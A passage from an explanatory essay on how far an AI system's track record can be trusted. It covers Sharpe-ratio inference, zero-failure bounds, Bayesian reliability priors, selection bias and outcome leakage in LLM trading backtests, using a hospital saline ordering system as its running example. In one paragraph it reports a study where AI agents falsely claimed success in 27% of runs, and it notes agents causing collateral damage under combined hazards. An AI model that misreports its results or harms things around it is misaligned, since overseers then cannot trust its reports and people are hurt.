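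López de Prado's *The Sharp Razor* gives the example of a fund with an annual ratio of 1.59 over two years and a skewness of about −2.4. If its returns were normal, the fund would score 98.2% and pass a 95% test against zero. After the correction for skewness and kurtosis, it scores 91.3% and fails. It would need a third year at the same ratio to pass.

The benchmark matters even more than the shape of the returns. With an observed annual ratio of 1 and normally distributed monthly returns, raising the benchmark from zero to 0.5 lengthens the required record from 2.9 years to 11.4. López de Prado concludes that only a few hedge fund styles perform better than luck would explain, but that conclusion depends on the higher benchmark. Of the 32 indices he lists, 28 beat zero at 95% confidence and only nine beat 0.5. If a fund wants to replace its managers with an AI system, the benchmark is the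 managers' own ratio, which is also an estimate and so adds uncertainty.

The minimum track record length leaves out power, so it is not directly comparable with the 155 weeks calculated earlier. For the distributor's weekly ratio of 0.2, it is about 70 weeks. An observed ratio of 0.2 becomes significant at that length, but a system whose true ratio is 0.2 has only about an even chance of showing a ratio at least that high. Planning for 80% power would similarly lengthen the 35-month record to about six and a half years. *Sharpe Ratio Inference* (López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, 2026) lists neglect of power among five common errors in judging investment skill, and derives a formula for returns that are both non-normal and correlated over time.

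Correlation over time can also distort the ratio itself. Deng and colleagues cite a finding by the economist Andrew Lo that positive correlation between months makes hedge funds' annual ratios look too high. If that correlation is 0.2 and fades as in the distributor's example, a fund with an apparent annual ratio of 1 really has one of about 0.83. *Testing Sharpe ratio* (2019) has tables of the lowest statistically significant ratio for a given record length and degree of correlation. Returns can also alternate between calm and turbulent periods. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Inference under Volatility Clustering and Heavy Tails* (López de Prado, Porcu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for this case and shows that uncertainty falls with the square root of the record's length only under certain conditions. None of these calculations accounts for how many strategies an investor tried before picking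 one. *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and López de Prado, 2014) corrects for that.

### Why more frequent data hardly help

Measuring a fund's returns every day instead of every month does little to shorten the wait, because it barely improves the estimate of the average return. If a share rises from $100 to $121 over two years, its average growth is 10% a year, whatever the daily prices were in between.

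Measuring returns more often doesn't reduce the uncertainty in their average. If annual returns have a standard deviation of 20%, the standard error of the average after 16 years is 20% / √16, or 5 percentage points. Using the roughly 4,000 daily returns from those years gives the same standard error once the average is annualized. Daily returns do give a much better estimate of the standard deviation, which is why López de Prado's tables show a small benefit from using them. Showing that a Sharpe ratio of 1 is above zero takes 2.90 years of monthly returns or 2.71 years of daily ones, a difference of just over two months for about 21 times as many observations per year.

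Learning about an average return therefore takes calendar time. In his lecture notes, the economist Dybvig puts the typical standard deviation of the noise specific to one share at 30% to 40% a year, and says that luck dominates performance even over ten years. With a standard deviation of 35%, the standard error of the average annual return after ten years is still 11 percentage points, far more than most investors could expect to gain through skill.

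The number of decisions still matters. A trading system that makes hundreds of unrelated bets a day can have a small standard deviation relative to its average return, and may show better average performance within months. But dividing the same bet into smaller pieces doesn't help. If the distributor splits each weekly saline order into seven daily ones, its log will have seven times as many entries but little new information about whether the system can anticipate demand.

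Waiting for a longer record may help less than expected, because the true average may change in the meantime. *The Performance of Characteristic Sorted Portfolios* finds that, for share portfolios chosen by company characteristics, allowing for plausible, persistent changes in expected returns often doubles the standard error of the long-run average. If the error otherwise shrinks with the square root of time, offsetting that doubling would take a record four times as long.

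### What a short record can support

Few organisations will wait three years, and the supplier may replace the underlying model before then. A shorter record can still show a large effect. Under the original assumptions, 26 weeks would be enough to detect an average saving of about $4,900 a week.

A short record can also be enough to show that the system does not make average performance much worse. If the distributor only needs to know that the system does not lose more than 3,000 dollars a week on average, and it really saves 2,000, the gap between the two is 5,000 dollars and 25 weeks are enough. That may be sufficient for gloves, where most mistakes are reversible, but it would not show that the system saves money.

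The chance that a system works, given that it passed a test, depends on how similar systems have performed. Assuming that this chance is 95% is an error that López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd also include in their list. Imagine 100 ordering systems, of which 10 save 2,000 dollars a week and 90 save nothing. A test with 80% power and a 5% error rate would approve, on average, eight of the good systems and 4.5 of the useless ones, so 36% of the approved systems would be useless. If half of the 100 were good, that share would be about 6%.

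Shrinkage is a way of using this prior evidence. It moves a system's observed average towards the average of a comparison group, and moves it further when the system's own record is short. The weight on the system's own record is

w = t² / (t² + s² / n)

where t is the standard deviation of the true average savings within the group. The group's average receives the remaining weight, 1 − w. If t is 1,000 dollars, a 26-week record has a weight of

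1 million / (1 million + 100 million / 26) ≈ 0.21

Suppose the system has saved an average of 2,000 dollars a week over those 26 weeks. The table shows how the conclusion depends on the comparison group. For each of the two groups, the true saving exceeds the bound with 95% probability, if the assumptions about the group are right and its true averages follow a normal distribution.

| Comparison group | Group's average saving | Estimate for this system | Lower 95% bound |
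|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2,000 dollars | −1,230 dollars |
| The same product at other hospital distributors | 2,000 dollars | 2,000 dollars | 530 dollars |
| All AI ordering systems | 0 dollars | 410 dollars | −1,050 dollars |

The system passes with one group and fails with the other, although its results are the same. Choosing the group is a judgement, and a manager who wants to approve the system can usually find a group that supports approval. With the favourable group, the lower bound would already have been about 355 dollars before the trial began, so half a year of results did little to strengthen the case.

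Refusing to choose a group still makes an assumption, that a saving of 200,000 dollars a week is no less plausible in advance than one of 2,000. It is better to choose the group before the trial, include customers who abandoned the product, and check whether the decision changes under other reasonable groups. A longer record also makes the choice matter less. If the system's average saving were still 2,000 dollars after 155 weeks, the lower bounds would be about 970 dollars with the first group and 190 with the second, so the system would pass with either.

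The distributor can also apply shrinkage to its own products. Four weeks of results for a new type of glove are weak evidence by themselves, so the average for other gloves is a sensible starting point. The average of all 50 products would be a poor starting point for saline, because most of them have little in common with it.

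## Why a clean record says little about rare disasters

A test of average savings includes only the losses that have already happened. A fund that sells insurance against a market crash might gain about 1% in an ordinary month and lose 80% of its money in a crash, which comes once in 60 months on average. Over the long run, it would lose about 0.35% a month. Even so, about 55% of such funds would get through three years without a crash and gain 43%.

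If the ordinary returns have a standard deviation of 0.5% and a safe asset returns nothing, the fund's monthly Sharpe ratio before a crash is 2. By the formula in the previous section, three months of such returns would be a long enough record, but the formula can't correct for a crash that hasn't happened yet. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) describes the same error in the American mortgage market, where models based on the normal distribution underestimated the chance that many borrowers would default at once.

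An ordering system can appear to save money while losing it on average if it holds less saline. Suppose it saves the distributor 2,000 dollars in an ordinary week but adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of a supply failure that costs 5 million dollars. It then loses an average of 3,000 dollars a week. The chance of going 155 weeks without one of these added failures is 86%, and in that case the system has an 80% chance of passing the test of average savings. The distributor can learn more by checking where the savings come from. If saline reserves fell from three weeks of demand to one when the system took over, some of the savings came from accepting a higher risk of running out.

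### The zero-failure bound

Suppose the system has worked for n weeks without a supply failure. If the probability of a failure is p in every week and the weeks are independent, the probability of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With any higher failure rate, a clean record would occur less than 5% of the time. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

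After five clean years, or 260 weeks, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1.15% a week. At that rate, the chance of at least one failure in the next year is 45%. The true rate may be far lower, but five clean years are not enough to rule out one this high.

The distributor's break-even limit was one added failure in 2,500 weeks. Bringing the bound down to that level takes about 7,500 weeks without a failure, or 144 years. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 11,900 weeks. If the buyers already cause one failure every 5,000 weeks, the system's limit rises to three failures in 5,000 weeks, and the time required without a failure falls to 96 years.

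A clean five-year record does little to distinguish good systems from bad ones. A system exactly at the break-even rate would have one 90% of the time, and a system that fails ten times as often would have one 35% of the time. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) reports a small demonstration in which AI models were given a tool that failed at random at known rates. In 90 combinations of model and setting, with failure rates from 0.1% down to 0.01%, the tool never failed in up to 50 trials, so the records looked identical although the rates differed by a factor of ten.

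A clean record means even less if the number of trials isn't reported. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), which examined AI developers' published evaluations, points out that a result of 0% cannot be interpreted without that number. Ten clean trials are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%, while 1,000 are consistent with a rate of up to only 0.3%. The paper adds that one of OpenAI's counts came from repeated runs of a single task, which are not independent trials.

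### Pooling many sites

If 100 distributors used the same system, they would together accumulate 7,500 clean weeks in 75 calendar weeks. Pooling their records this way works only if the sites have the same failure rate and fail independently.

Sites that use the same AI model may well fail at the same time. If the model misreads a manufacturer's notice about a factory closure, it may misread it at every site in the same week, and all 100 distributors will then compete for the same emergency stock. For shared failures like this, 75 weeks at 100 sites provide only 75 observations. The bound is therefore about 1 in 25 weeks, compared with 1 in 2,500 weeks for failures that affect one site at a time.

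Using different models would reduce this problem but not remove it. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. Combining the programs improved reliability, but by much less than if they had failed independently. One reason is that some inputs are hard for everyone, so when one program fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too.

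Many short records can also miss faults that take time to appear. Daniels and Tudor imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours without failing, then fail the next day. A hundred copies would all fail on that day. Similarly, 75 weeks at 100 sites might not include any renewals of a three-year supply contract.

The sites may also differ. One distributor may have four saline suppliers and another only one, so a clean record at the first is weak evidence about the second. Littlewood and Wright (1995), in *A Bayesian Model that Combines Disparate Evidence*, calculated how far the success of earlier products should raise confidence in a similar new one. The increase was modest even when none of the earlier products had failed. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for the chance that a development method will succeed the next time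 it is used. If it has succeeded all n times so far, and nothing else is known about it, the expected chance is (n + 1) / (n + 2). Ten successful installations therefore leave an 8% chance that the eleventh will fall short, assuming someone could establish that all ten had met the standard.

### An even chance of another clean run

Littlewood and Strigini also asked how long a program with a clean record is likely to keep working. If it has run for x hours without failing, and the observer had no earlier knowledge of it, the probability that it survives another t hours is

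x / (x + t)

When t equals x, this is one half. After five clean years, the distributor's system would have an even chance of another five. Its chance of a failure in the next year would be 17%. This is lower than the 45% above because the 17% averages over all possible failure rates, weighted by how well each fits the record, while the 45% uses the highest rate within the bound.

The result assumes that the failure rate stays constant and that the tests represent actual use. Littlewood and Strigini deliberately set aside doubts about whether the tests are representative. The result also assumes that, before the test, every failure rate from zero upwards was equally plausible. They call this prior "rather unrealistic", so they also worked out what an expert observer would have to believe.

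In one of the paper's examples, the observer sees the program run for 1,000 hours without failure. To conclude that it has an even chance of lasting a million more, the observer must already have put that chance at 46% before the test. The 1,000 hours raised it by only four percentage points.

Littlewood and Strigini returned to the problem in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and found that their basic message still held. Cheaper computing had made very long simulated tests possible, but the results depended on the accuracy of the simulation and of the program that recognises failures. The distributor could simulate 7,500 weeks of orders overnight, but a clean result would show only that the system copes with the supply problems the simulation's programmers thought of.

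### The figures in IEC 61508

Engineers use the same arithmetic for equipment such as emergency shutdown systems. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). An advisory annex, which Daniels and Tudor reproduce, lists how many demands (occasions when the safety function has to act) software must handle without failure to qualify for each level.

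| Level | Probability of failure per demand | Clean demands, 95% confidence | Clean demands, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 300 | 460 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 |

Each count is large enough to demonstrate the strictest rate in its range. For one case, *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives a more exact figure of 4,602 failure-free demands to support 99% confidence that the probability of failure is below 1 in 1,000. If each week counts as one demand, the distributor's limit of 1 in 2,500 falls within the range for SIL 3.

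These numbers apply only if the mix of inputs is identical to that in future use, the probability of failure stays constant, and someone detects every failure. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, therefore warn against simply "plugging in" the hours from a log. They describe a program whose developer assured assessors that it did not depend on satellite navigation signals. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the program soon stopped working properly.

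Detecting every failure is particularly hard with AI agents. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) tested 16 models and found that they falsely claimed success in an average of 27% of runs, even without added hazards. The distributor should therefore count supply failures from hospitals' records, not from the system's reports.

Daniels and Tudor reject the approach for most software, because a program's memory of earlier events can change its chance of failing. For example, a counter may work 65,535 times and then fail on the next use. Ladkin and Littlewood accept that the statistics require each run to start afresh, and show that some protection systems meet this condition. An ordering system doesn't, since it starts each week with the stock left by its earlier orders. Daniels and Tudor's objection is a reason to trust a clean record even less than the formula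 suggests.

### Adding a prior belief

A distributor usually knows something about a system before the trial. Conservative Bayesian inference uses this knowledge but requires an assessor to state only a partial belief, not a probability for every possible failure rate. The method updates every prior consistent with that belief with the test results and gives the most pessimistic conclusion.

In an example from Bishop and colleagues, an assessor is 99% confident that the probability of failure is no more than 1 in 2,000. Before any tests, the worst prior that fits this belief puts 99% of the probability on exactly 1 in 2,000 and the remaining 1% on certain failure. The average is

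0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.0105

This is about 1 in 95. Fifty clean demands make very high failure rates implausible and improve the figure to about 1 in 1,750. Further clean demands barely improve it. It can never be better than 1 in 2,000, because the assessor has not said how likely the lower rates are. The distributor needs 1 in 2,500, so with this prior no clean record would be long enough.

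The assessor could also state a belief about lower failure rates, but Bishop and colleagues note that experts are bad at judging such extreme probabilities. They suggest asking instead for the probability that the system has no faults. *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2018) defines a perfect system as one that will never fail, however long it operates. The next table applies Bishop and colleagues' figures to the distributor, with one demand a week. In every column, the assessor is 99% confident that the failure rate is no more than 1 in 2,000.

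| Clean weeks | No belief in perfection | 10% chance of perfection | 50% chance of perfection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 95 | 1 in 96 | 1 in 98 |
| 50 | 1 in 1,750 | 1 in 1,920 | 1 in 3,140 |
| 100 | 1 in 1,860 | 1 in 2,070 | 1 in 3,600 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,980 | 1 in 2,360 | 1 in 5,290 |

An assessor who thinks there is a 50% chance that the system is perfect can approve it after 50 weeks, while the zero-failure bound requires 144 years. An assessor who puts the chance at 10% still can't approve it after 19 years. Both have the same test results, so the decision depends on the prior. This is the main objection to the method, and the table supports it. The method's advantage is that assessors write down their prior belief, so others can ask for the evidence behind it.

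Confidence that a system is perfect also helps in predicting its reliability over long periods. To be 99% confident of 1,000 weeks without a failure, the distributor would need a failure rate of no more than about 1 in 100,000 a week. If it were 99% confident that the system was perfect, it could be at least 99% confident of no failures over any number of weeks.

Zhao and colleagues consider perfection plausible when a design is simple enough for its developers to have got everything right. A short program that blocks any saline order smaller than the reorder rule's could be that simple, but an AI model that reads hospitals' emails and weighs suppliers' offers hardly is. Suppose the AI system would place a dangerously small order once in 250 weeks, and there is a 5% chance that the blocking program has a fault. Zhao and colleagues cite a proof that, in a design like this, the combined failure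 rate is at most the product of the two, here once in 5,000 weeks. The proof requires that, once both probabilities are known, learning that the AI system has failed gives no further information about whether the blocking program is perfect. Multiplying the failure rates of two imperfect programs would be wrong, because the same difficult case may cause both to fail.

A clean record can be much weaker evidence if the tests may not be independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows that, under worst-case assumptions, a growing clean record can eventually lower confidence that a system meets its limit. An endless run of successes suggests either that the system has no faults or that the tests are too alike to reveal them, so an assessor who rules out a fault-free system must conclude that the tests are too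 alike. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that confidence does not fall in this way if the assessor thinks the system may be fault-free. In its example of a nuclear protection system, the assessor puts the chance of that at 70%.

The worst prior also depends on the question the distributor asks. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), which applied the method to self-driving cars, warns that a prior that is pessimistic for one question can be optimistic for another. The distributor would therefore need separate calculations for the chance of a failure next week and the chance of ten years without one.

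### Near misses

Near misses are more common than disasters, so they seem to offer a quicker way to learn. Suppose the distributor defines one as a week in which saline stock falls below two days of demand, and this happens once every 20 weeks. Five years would include about 13 near misses, enough for a rough estimate of how often they occur.

The distributor also needs to know how often a near miss turns into a supply failure. If near misses happen once every 20 weeks, no more than 1 in 125 can turn into a failure if the distributor is to stay within 1 failure in 2,500 weeks. Showing this from the record alone requires 375 near misses without a failure, which would take 7,500 weeks, the same as before.

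Near misses save time only if evidence about the remaining steps comes from elsewhere. For example, the distributor could use emergency orders for all 50 products to estimate how often they arrive late. If 1 in 10 arrives late, and other distributors can't lend saline 1 time in 15, then 1 near miss in 150 leads to a failure. But multiplying these rates assumes the problems are unrelated. A fire at the main saline factory could empty the shelf, delay the emergency order and leave every other distributor short at the same time.

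Near misses are a useful warning even without an estimate of the failure rate. If they happened every 40 weeks under the buyers and happen every 20 weeks under the AI system, the system is probably working with less margin, although neither has yet caused a failure.

### Stress tests

A stress test creates the dangerous situation instead of waiting for it. Suppose port strikes happen about once in 500 weeks, and the system gets through 300 varied, independent simulations of a strike without a supply failure. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 1% per strike, or one strike-related failure per 50,000 weeks. This is a large gain from a few days of testing, provided the simulated strikes resemble real ones and the estimated strike frequency is right.

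The result covers only the hazards the testers included, and hazards can interact. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, the share of runs with collateral damage rose from 1.5% without added hazards to 20.0% with several at once. Of the failures in the combined tests, 18.9% appeared in none of the matching single-hazard tests. One hazard alone caused collateral damage in 25.2% of runs, so combinations were not always worse. The distributor should therefore test a port strike and a flu epidemic both separately and together.

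Littlewood and Strigini regard stress testing of software mainly as a way to find faults. An engineer who loads a bridge with twice its normal traffic can infer that it will carry normal traffic safely. The same inference doesn't hold for software, because an unusual combination of ordinary inputs can cause a failure that heavier loads would never reveal. An AI system that copes with a month-long strike may still fail when a supplier changes its packaging from 10 bags a case to 12.

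### Analysing the design

Some evidence comes from examining a system instead of running it. For example, programmers can prove mathematically that certain programs satisfy a specification. Littlewood and Strigini object that such a proof applies to a description of the program and its surroundings, and that this description may not match reality. Daniels and Tudor reply that methods of proof have improved a great deal since 1993, though Tudor's company sells a tool for such proofs.

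They also cite the record of commercial aviation, where no passenger aircraft has been lost because software developed to the industry's standard failed to implement its requirements. But they acknowledge that several accidents involved software that did what its requirements specified. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the software pushed the nose down after a sensor failed, as its requirements specified. An ordering system could likewise minimise the distributor's costs as instructed and leave hospitals short, because its instructions didn't account for cancelled operations. Reviewers of a design therefore have to examine the objective as well as the program.

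An organisation can also reduce the evidence it needs by changing the design. Bishop and colleagues describe an example from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. The reactor's shutdown software originally had to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the station had a simpler hardware backup. After the reactor was licensed, extensive testing supported the less strict requirement with high confidence.

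The distributor's equivalent would be a reserve of saline that the AI system cannot use. If the reserve prevents 99% of the supply failures that the system would otherwise cause, the system can make a mistake that would lead to one once in 25 weeks and still meet the limit of 1 in 2,500. About 75 clean weeks at a single site would be enough to show that. The distributor would have to subtract the cost of the reserve from its savings and find evidence for the 99%, for instance through regular drills. It should also buy the reserve from a different manufacturer, since a recall of contaminated saline could otherwise remove both the regular stock and the reserve.

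## Records inflated by selection and leaked outcomes

Suppose the distributor tests 20 AI ordering systems and keeps the one with the best record. If none of them saves anything and their results are independent, each has a 5% chance of passing the test of average savings, but the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A record can also mislead because the system had information about the outcomes, which can easily happen when a vendor tests a language model on past data. A longer record doesn't correct for leaked outcomes, and it reduces the effect of selection only if nobody uses the extra data to try more systems.

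Most of the evidence on both faults comes from investing, where researchers can test thousands of strategies on the same price history.

### The best of many strategies

A backtest is a simulation of how a strategy would have performed on past data. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, calculate how good the best backtest will look when an analyst tries N strategies and none has any skill. After one year, the annual Sharpe ratio of an unskilled strategy is roughly normally distributed around 0, with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of N independent ratios is then, on average, about

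(1 − γ) × Z(1 − 1/N) + γ × Z(1 − 1/(eN))

Z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p, γ is about 0.577 and e is about 2.718. For a record of y years, the analyst divides the result by √y.

| Unskilled strategies tried | Best Sharpe ratio on average, one year of data | Best Sharpe ratio on average, five years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 |
| 45 | 2.24 | 1.00 |
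| 100 | 2.53 | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 |

The best Sharpe ratio grows slowly with the number of trials, but even a small search can mislead. An analyst who tries 45 variants on five years of data can expect the best to have a ratio of about 1, even if none has any skill. Judged as a single record, those five years would comfortably exceed the minimum track record length of 35 months. The chance that at least one of 45 independent variants reaches that ratio is about 44%, and it takes about 180 variants to raise the chance to 90%, so Bailey and colleagues overstate the risk when they write that anyone who tries more than 45 is "almost guaranteed" to find such a strategy. Variants of one idea also tend to resemble each other, so 45 of them may amount to far fewer independent trials.

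Analysts often guard against selection by holding back part of the data for a final test. This fails if they try many strategies on the held-back data too. Bailey and colleagues praise the researchers Leinweber and Sisk, who presented a strategy at a conference and announced that they would publish its results six months later. Because those results did not exist yet, nobody could have tuned the strategy to them.

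### The deflated Sharpe ratio

The deflated Sharpe ratio, which Bailey and López de Prado introduced in 2014, corrects for both selection and returns that are not normally distributed. It compares the observed ratio with a threshold that rises with the number of trials. The threshold, SR₀, is the expected maximum from the formula above, multiplied by the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across all the trials. The score is

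Φ((SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − skewness × SR + (kurtosis − 1) / 4 × SR²))

T is the number of returns, Φ converts the result into a probability, and all the ratios are per period. A score of at least 95% usually counts as a pass.

A strategy with 60 normally distributed monthly returns and an annual Sharpe ratio of 1 scores 98.5% if it was the only one the analyst tried, 74% if it was the best of 10, and 50% if it was the best of 45. These scores assume that the trials' Sharpe ratios vary only as much as chance would make them. An investor who sees only the winning strategy's returns can calculate its Sharpe ratio, skewness and kurtosis, but needs the seller to disclose the number of trials and how widely their results varied.

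Counting trials takes some care. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a researcher who tests four prompts with three memory settings and runs each combination five times. The researcher has 12 candidates when picking the combination with the best average, but 60 when picking the best single run. The count must also include abandoned versions and changes made after seeing results.

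AI agents can make this problem worse because they can run the search themselves. Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, had GPT-4.1 compose 100 strategies for large American shares and recorded every test. The best strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69 in 2017–2021, compared with 1.15 for holding the shares in equal amounts. After 102 recorded trials, the threshold was 1.21, which gave the strategy a failing deflated score of 86%. Its Sharpe ratio fell to 0.18 in 2022–2025, a period the search had not used. It earned 4.7% over those four years, while holding the shares earned 40.8%.

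A strategy that fails this test may still have value. In five smaller searches, the winning strategies all failed it but went on to earn between 26% and 33% over the same four years. Later profits do not prove skill, however, since a strategy that chose its holdings at random earned 23% over nine years in another of Gencay's experiments.

Gencay also estimates the probability of backtest overfitting, which is how often the winner on one half of the data falls below the median strategy on the other half. The method divides the history into 16 blocks and tries every way of splitting them in half. For a search among exchange-traded funds, the probability was 80%, and the winner later lost money. For the strategy with the ratio of 1.69, it was only 1%, because that strategy stayed ahead of the other candidates, most of which were losing money. A low probability therefore shows that the winner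 is better than its rivals, which may not be good enough.

### Choosing between AI vendors

The distributor faces the same problem when it compares vendors. Suppose it runs 20 ordering systems in shadow operation for a year, and the weekly differences in cost have a standard deviation of 10,000 dollars. Even if all 20 are useless, the best will appear to save about 2,600 dollars a week on average, more than the 2,280 dollars needed to pass a one-year test of a single system. To keep the overall chance of approving a useless system at 5%, the distributor would have to require apparent savings of about 3,900 dollars a week, which a system that truly saves 2,000 would reach only about 9% of the time.

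It is usually better to use the first year to choose one system and then test that system alone on new weeks, although this takes longer. The ordinary threshold applies to the second test because the distributor is no longer using it to pick a winner. Cutting the list to two or three vendors before the trial, based on criteria such as price and references, also makes the problem much smaller.

Vendors also select which results to show the distributor. A vendor with 200 customers can publish its five best results as case studies, and one that tuned 50 versions of its system on a customer's old orders will show the version that did best. A new trial removes these effects, but the distributor still has to correct for its own choice among the vendors.

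### Outcomes that leak into a test

Look-ahead leakage occurs when a system tested on past data uses information that did not exist at the time of the decision. Correcting for luck cannot remove it. To show this, Gencay gave one strategy the next day's returns. Its Sharpe ratio was 34.7 in the design period and 51.5 in the later period, and its deflated score was 100%. Testing on held-back data did not expose the leak, because that data contained it too. Ratios this high would make investors suspicious, but a subtler leak could produce a believable one.

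Dates are a common source of leaks. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested a rule that buys a share after good earnings news and bets against it after bad news. Many backtests match headlines to prices by calendar date, so a headline from 16:05 is paired with the 16:00 closing price. With that method, the rule earned 0.32% per trade in 2026. When Wang released each headline when it was published and let the rule trade at the next opening price, it lost 0.067% per trade. The distributor would make the same mistake if it gave a system Friday's stock count to decide Friday morning's order.

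The choice of what to test can also leak information about later outcomes. Wang's test uses 56 of today's largest American companies. A portfolio holding their shares in equal amounts returned 40.1% in 2020, compared with 17.2% for a fund tracking the S&P 500, partly because the list leaves out companies that later shrank. A vendor that tests its system only on products the distributor still sells makes a similar selection.

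A language model's record can also be inflated because its training data may describe what happened. Wang asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. The distributor's own stock counts are unlikely to be in a model's training data, but news of a factory closure or a severe flu season probably is. If a vendor tests the model by replaying that year, it may order extra saline just before the shortage and appear to have foreseen it.

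Telling the model to ignore later events does not reliably prevent leakage. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) estimates that remembered outcomes contributed almost nothing to predictions of legal cases, more to predictions of basketball players' salaries, and most to rankings of shares.

### Returns before and after the training cutoff

*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested five published trading agents on periods before and after their model's training data ended. All five used GPT-4o, whose training data ends in October 2023, to trade shares in the Nasdaq-100 index. The market rose by similar amounts in the two periods, 13.8% from April to September 2021 and 13.4% from July to December 2024. The agents' total returns were 50% to 72% lower in the second period, and their Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower.

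Li and colleagues conclude that the agents were repeating history rather than trading. Three language models scored between 85% and 93% on different kinds of questions about past market events. When the researchers altered the agents' inputs, such as prices and earnings reports, between 69% and 82% of the predictions stayed the same. This last result is ambiguous, since an agent may ignore an input either because it remembers the answer or because it reasons badly.

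The drop in returns is also weaker evidence than it looks. An annual Sharpe ratio estimated from six months of trading has a standard error of about 1.4, and the five agents traded the same shares in the same months, so their results aren't independent. Two periods with similar market returns can still differ in how easy they are to trade. Li and colleagues also had an interest in finding a drop, because they were proposing their own agent as the remedy.

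Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, prove that comparing a model's accuracy on events before and after its cutoff cannot separate leakage from recent knowledge and real skill. Models know more about the period just before their cutoff, so their accuracy can fall as events become more distant, even without leakage. Four leading models appeared to have leaks under this comparison, although every question in the test was resolved after their cutoffs. Zhang and Stadie recommend looking for a sudden change at the cutoff itself, or comparing the model with a similar one that cannot have seen the outcomes. Li and colleagues' first period ends about two years before the cutoff and their second begins nine months after it, so their data can't reveal a sudden change.

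A model that remembers a period may also fail to use what it remembers. GPT-5.6 Luna's forecasts for 2022 were no better when Wang showed it the companies' real names than when he hid them. It is therefore hard to know how much leaked outcomes inflate any particular record. A buyer can still use old data to reject a system, because one that does badly even on years it may have read about has failed an easy test, but approving a system requires data from after its training cutoff.

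### Market exposure and skill

A test without leaks can still reward something other than skill. An investor can make money just by holding shares in a rising market, or by happening to favour a type of share that is doing well. Economists call these effects exposures, and the return left after subtracting them is alpha, which might reflect skill.

Wang's benchmark had six models from four vendors trade in a rising market (2026), a falling one (2022) and a crash followed by a rebound (2020), in 91 runs altogether. The models saw each headline only after it was published, and about half of the runs hid the companies' names. Exposures accounted for 78% of the return in the median run, and no run had a statistically significant alpha. In 2022 all six models lost less than the market on average, but only because they held less in shares. A simple trend-following rule earned more than every agent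 in 2026 and 2020.

A single run is weak evidence because its alpha has a standard error of about 7% a year, so a real advantage of 10% could easily go undetected. Across all the runs, alpha averaged −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, so the agents as a group probably had little or no skill. Wang also replaced each share that an agent traded with a random one from the same sector on the same day. The agents' choices ranked at the 54th percentile on average, where 50 would mean no skill. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026) found much the same for Chinese shares with hidden identities, where one model had a stock-picking alpha close to zero and the others had negative alphas.

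These results apply to agents that make one decision at a time, without tools, using public prices and news. Wang tested small and mid-sized models, so a stronger model or one with private data might do better.

Two other studies are more favourable. *TradingMoE* (2026) reports that its system, using a model released in March, beat a selection of rivals in simulated trades at live prices from April to June 2026. The model could not have memorised the outcomes, but three months of trading leaves a standard error of about 2 on an annual Sharpe ratio. *Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade?* (2026) hid company names from its system, which beat an S&P 500 fund's Sharpe ratio in all 20 runs. The runs used the same market history, so they show that the result is repeatable but not that it would hold in another year. Two variants of the system beat the fund in only 12 and 10 of their 20 runs. To check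 for leaks, the study shuffled the system's predictions among the shares, which removed their small correlation with returns. Shuffling would remove that correlation whether it came from a leak or a real signal, so the check cannot distinguish between them.

The distributor's equivalent of market exposure is the amount of stock it holds. In a year of shortages, any system that orders more will seem to perform well. Comparing the system with a reorder rule that holds the same average stock shows whether it also ordered the right products in the right weeks.

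### Live trials and replayed history

Outcomes cannot leak into a live trial because they have not happened yet. But a live trial cannot be repeated under the same conditions. A vendor that joins next year cannot compete on this year's events, and nobody can rerun a port strike to check whether the winner was lucky.

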